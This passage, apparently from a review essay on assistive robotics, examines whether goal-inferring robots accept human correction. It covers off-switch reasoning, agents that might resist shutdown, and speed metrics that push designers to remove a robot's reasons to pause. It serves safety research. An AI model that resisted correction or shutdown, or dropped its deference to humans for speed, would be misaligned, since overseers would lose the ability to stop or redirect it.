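The studies' data made robots better at interpreting corrections but was less useful for measuring the five numbers in Wängberg and colleagues' formula. A robot deciding whether to wait needs to know how often people stop a good action and how often they let a bad one through. In the experiments by Bajcsy and colleagues and by Zurek and colleagues, the researchers showed participants the correct path beforehand. This left little room for mistaken objections, so the data didn't show how far a robot should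 trust corrections.

Planning a whole task under uncertainty is intractable, but a robot could do one calculation with five numbers before an irreversible step, such as tipping a kettle. So the amount of computation required doesn't explain why these numbers are missing either.

The usual measures of success also favour confident robots. Suppose an arm is 90 per cent sure which cup its user wants. Asking takes three seconds, and a wrong grasp takes ten seconds to undo. Going ahead without asking loses only one second on average, so an arm that never asks is faster. If the wrong cup holds hot tea and the arm spills it, the measured loss is still ten seconds. Many of these researchers also asked people about control, trust or preference, but a designer who tuned a robot on time and joystick effort alone would steadily remove its reasons to pause.

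Some of the approximations may have made robots safer by accident. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists ignorance as one way to stop an agent resisting shutdown. An agent that plans as if nobody will ever switch it off has no reason to protect itself. Q-learning, a common method of learning by trial and error, can behave like this, because it calculates as though the agent will always be free to act optimally later. Javdani and colleagues' planner similarly leaves the user's future commands out of its calculations, so it doesn't foresee corrections and can't try to prevent them.

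By the same reasoning, it can't value one either, so it has no reason to protect the user's joystick. Ignorance removes the robot's motive to resist correction, but it doesn't provide the motive to preserve correction that a properly solved assistance game would. That second motive makes no difference on an arm with a fixed joystick. On a robot that can choose which sensors to monitor while it saves battery power, it might lead the robot to keep the microphone on.

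### Did the question of correction come back?

A last defence of the narrowing is that roboticists kept the formalism even where they left out the argument, so anyone could take up the argument again. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did something like this in 2026, when they used the tools of goal inference to ask whether a user can still redirect a robot that has guessed wrong. They present their answer partly as a remedy for overconfidence in goal-inferring robots and cite, among other work on that problem, Bobu and colleagues' study of robots whose list of objectives is incomplete. If safety and assistance had been studied separately for fifteen years, the two lines of research would probably have been harder to combine.

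However, only the ability to steer a robot came back, and its user still can't stop it. One paper is also thin evidence that the narrowing helped, particularly since one of its two authors had worked on both topics for years. Garber and colleagues returned to the off switch without using any results from robotics experiments.

Sharing a formalism can also mislead readers who know the off-switch result. When they see "assistance game" in a robotics paper, they may assume that the robot has a reason to accept correction. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot plays an assistance game but has no such reason. Freedman and Gleave warn safety researchers not to assume that formal results about corrigibility will carry over to real systems, and this warning applies more strongly when the system and the formal result share only the name of the game.

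Roboticists have mostly not encouraged this misreading, and those who studied physical corrections didn't even cite *The Off-Switch Game*. The risk is greater among people further from the research, such as a hospital choosing a care robot whose brochure mentions assistance games. The hospital would need to know whether the robot can carry on after a patient objects and, if so, what makes it stop.
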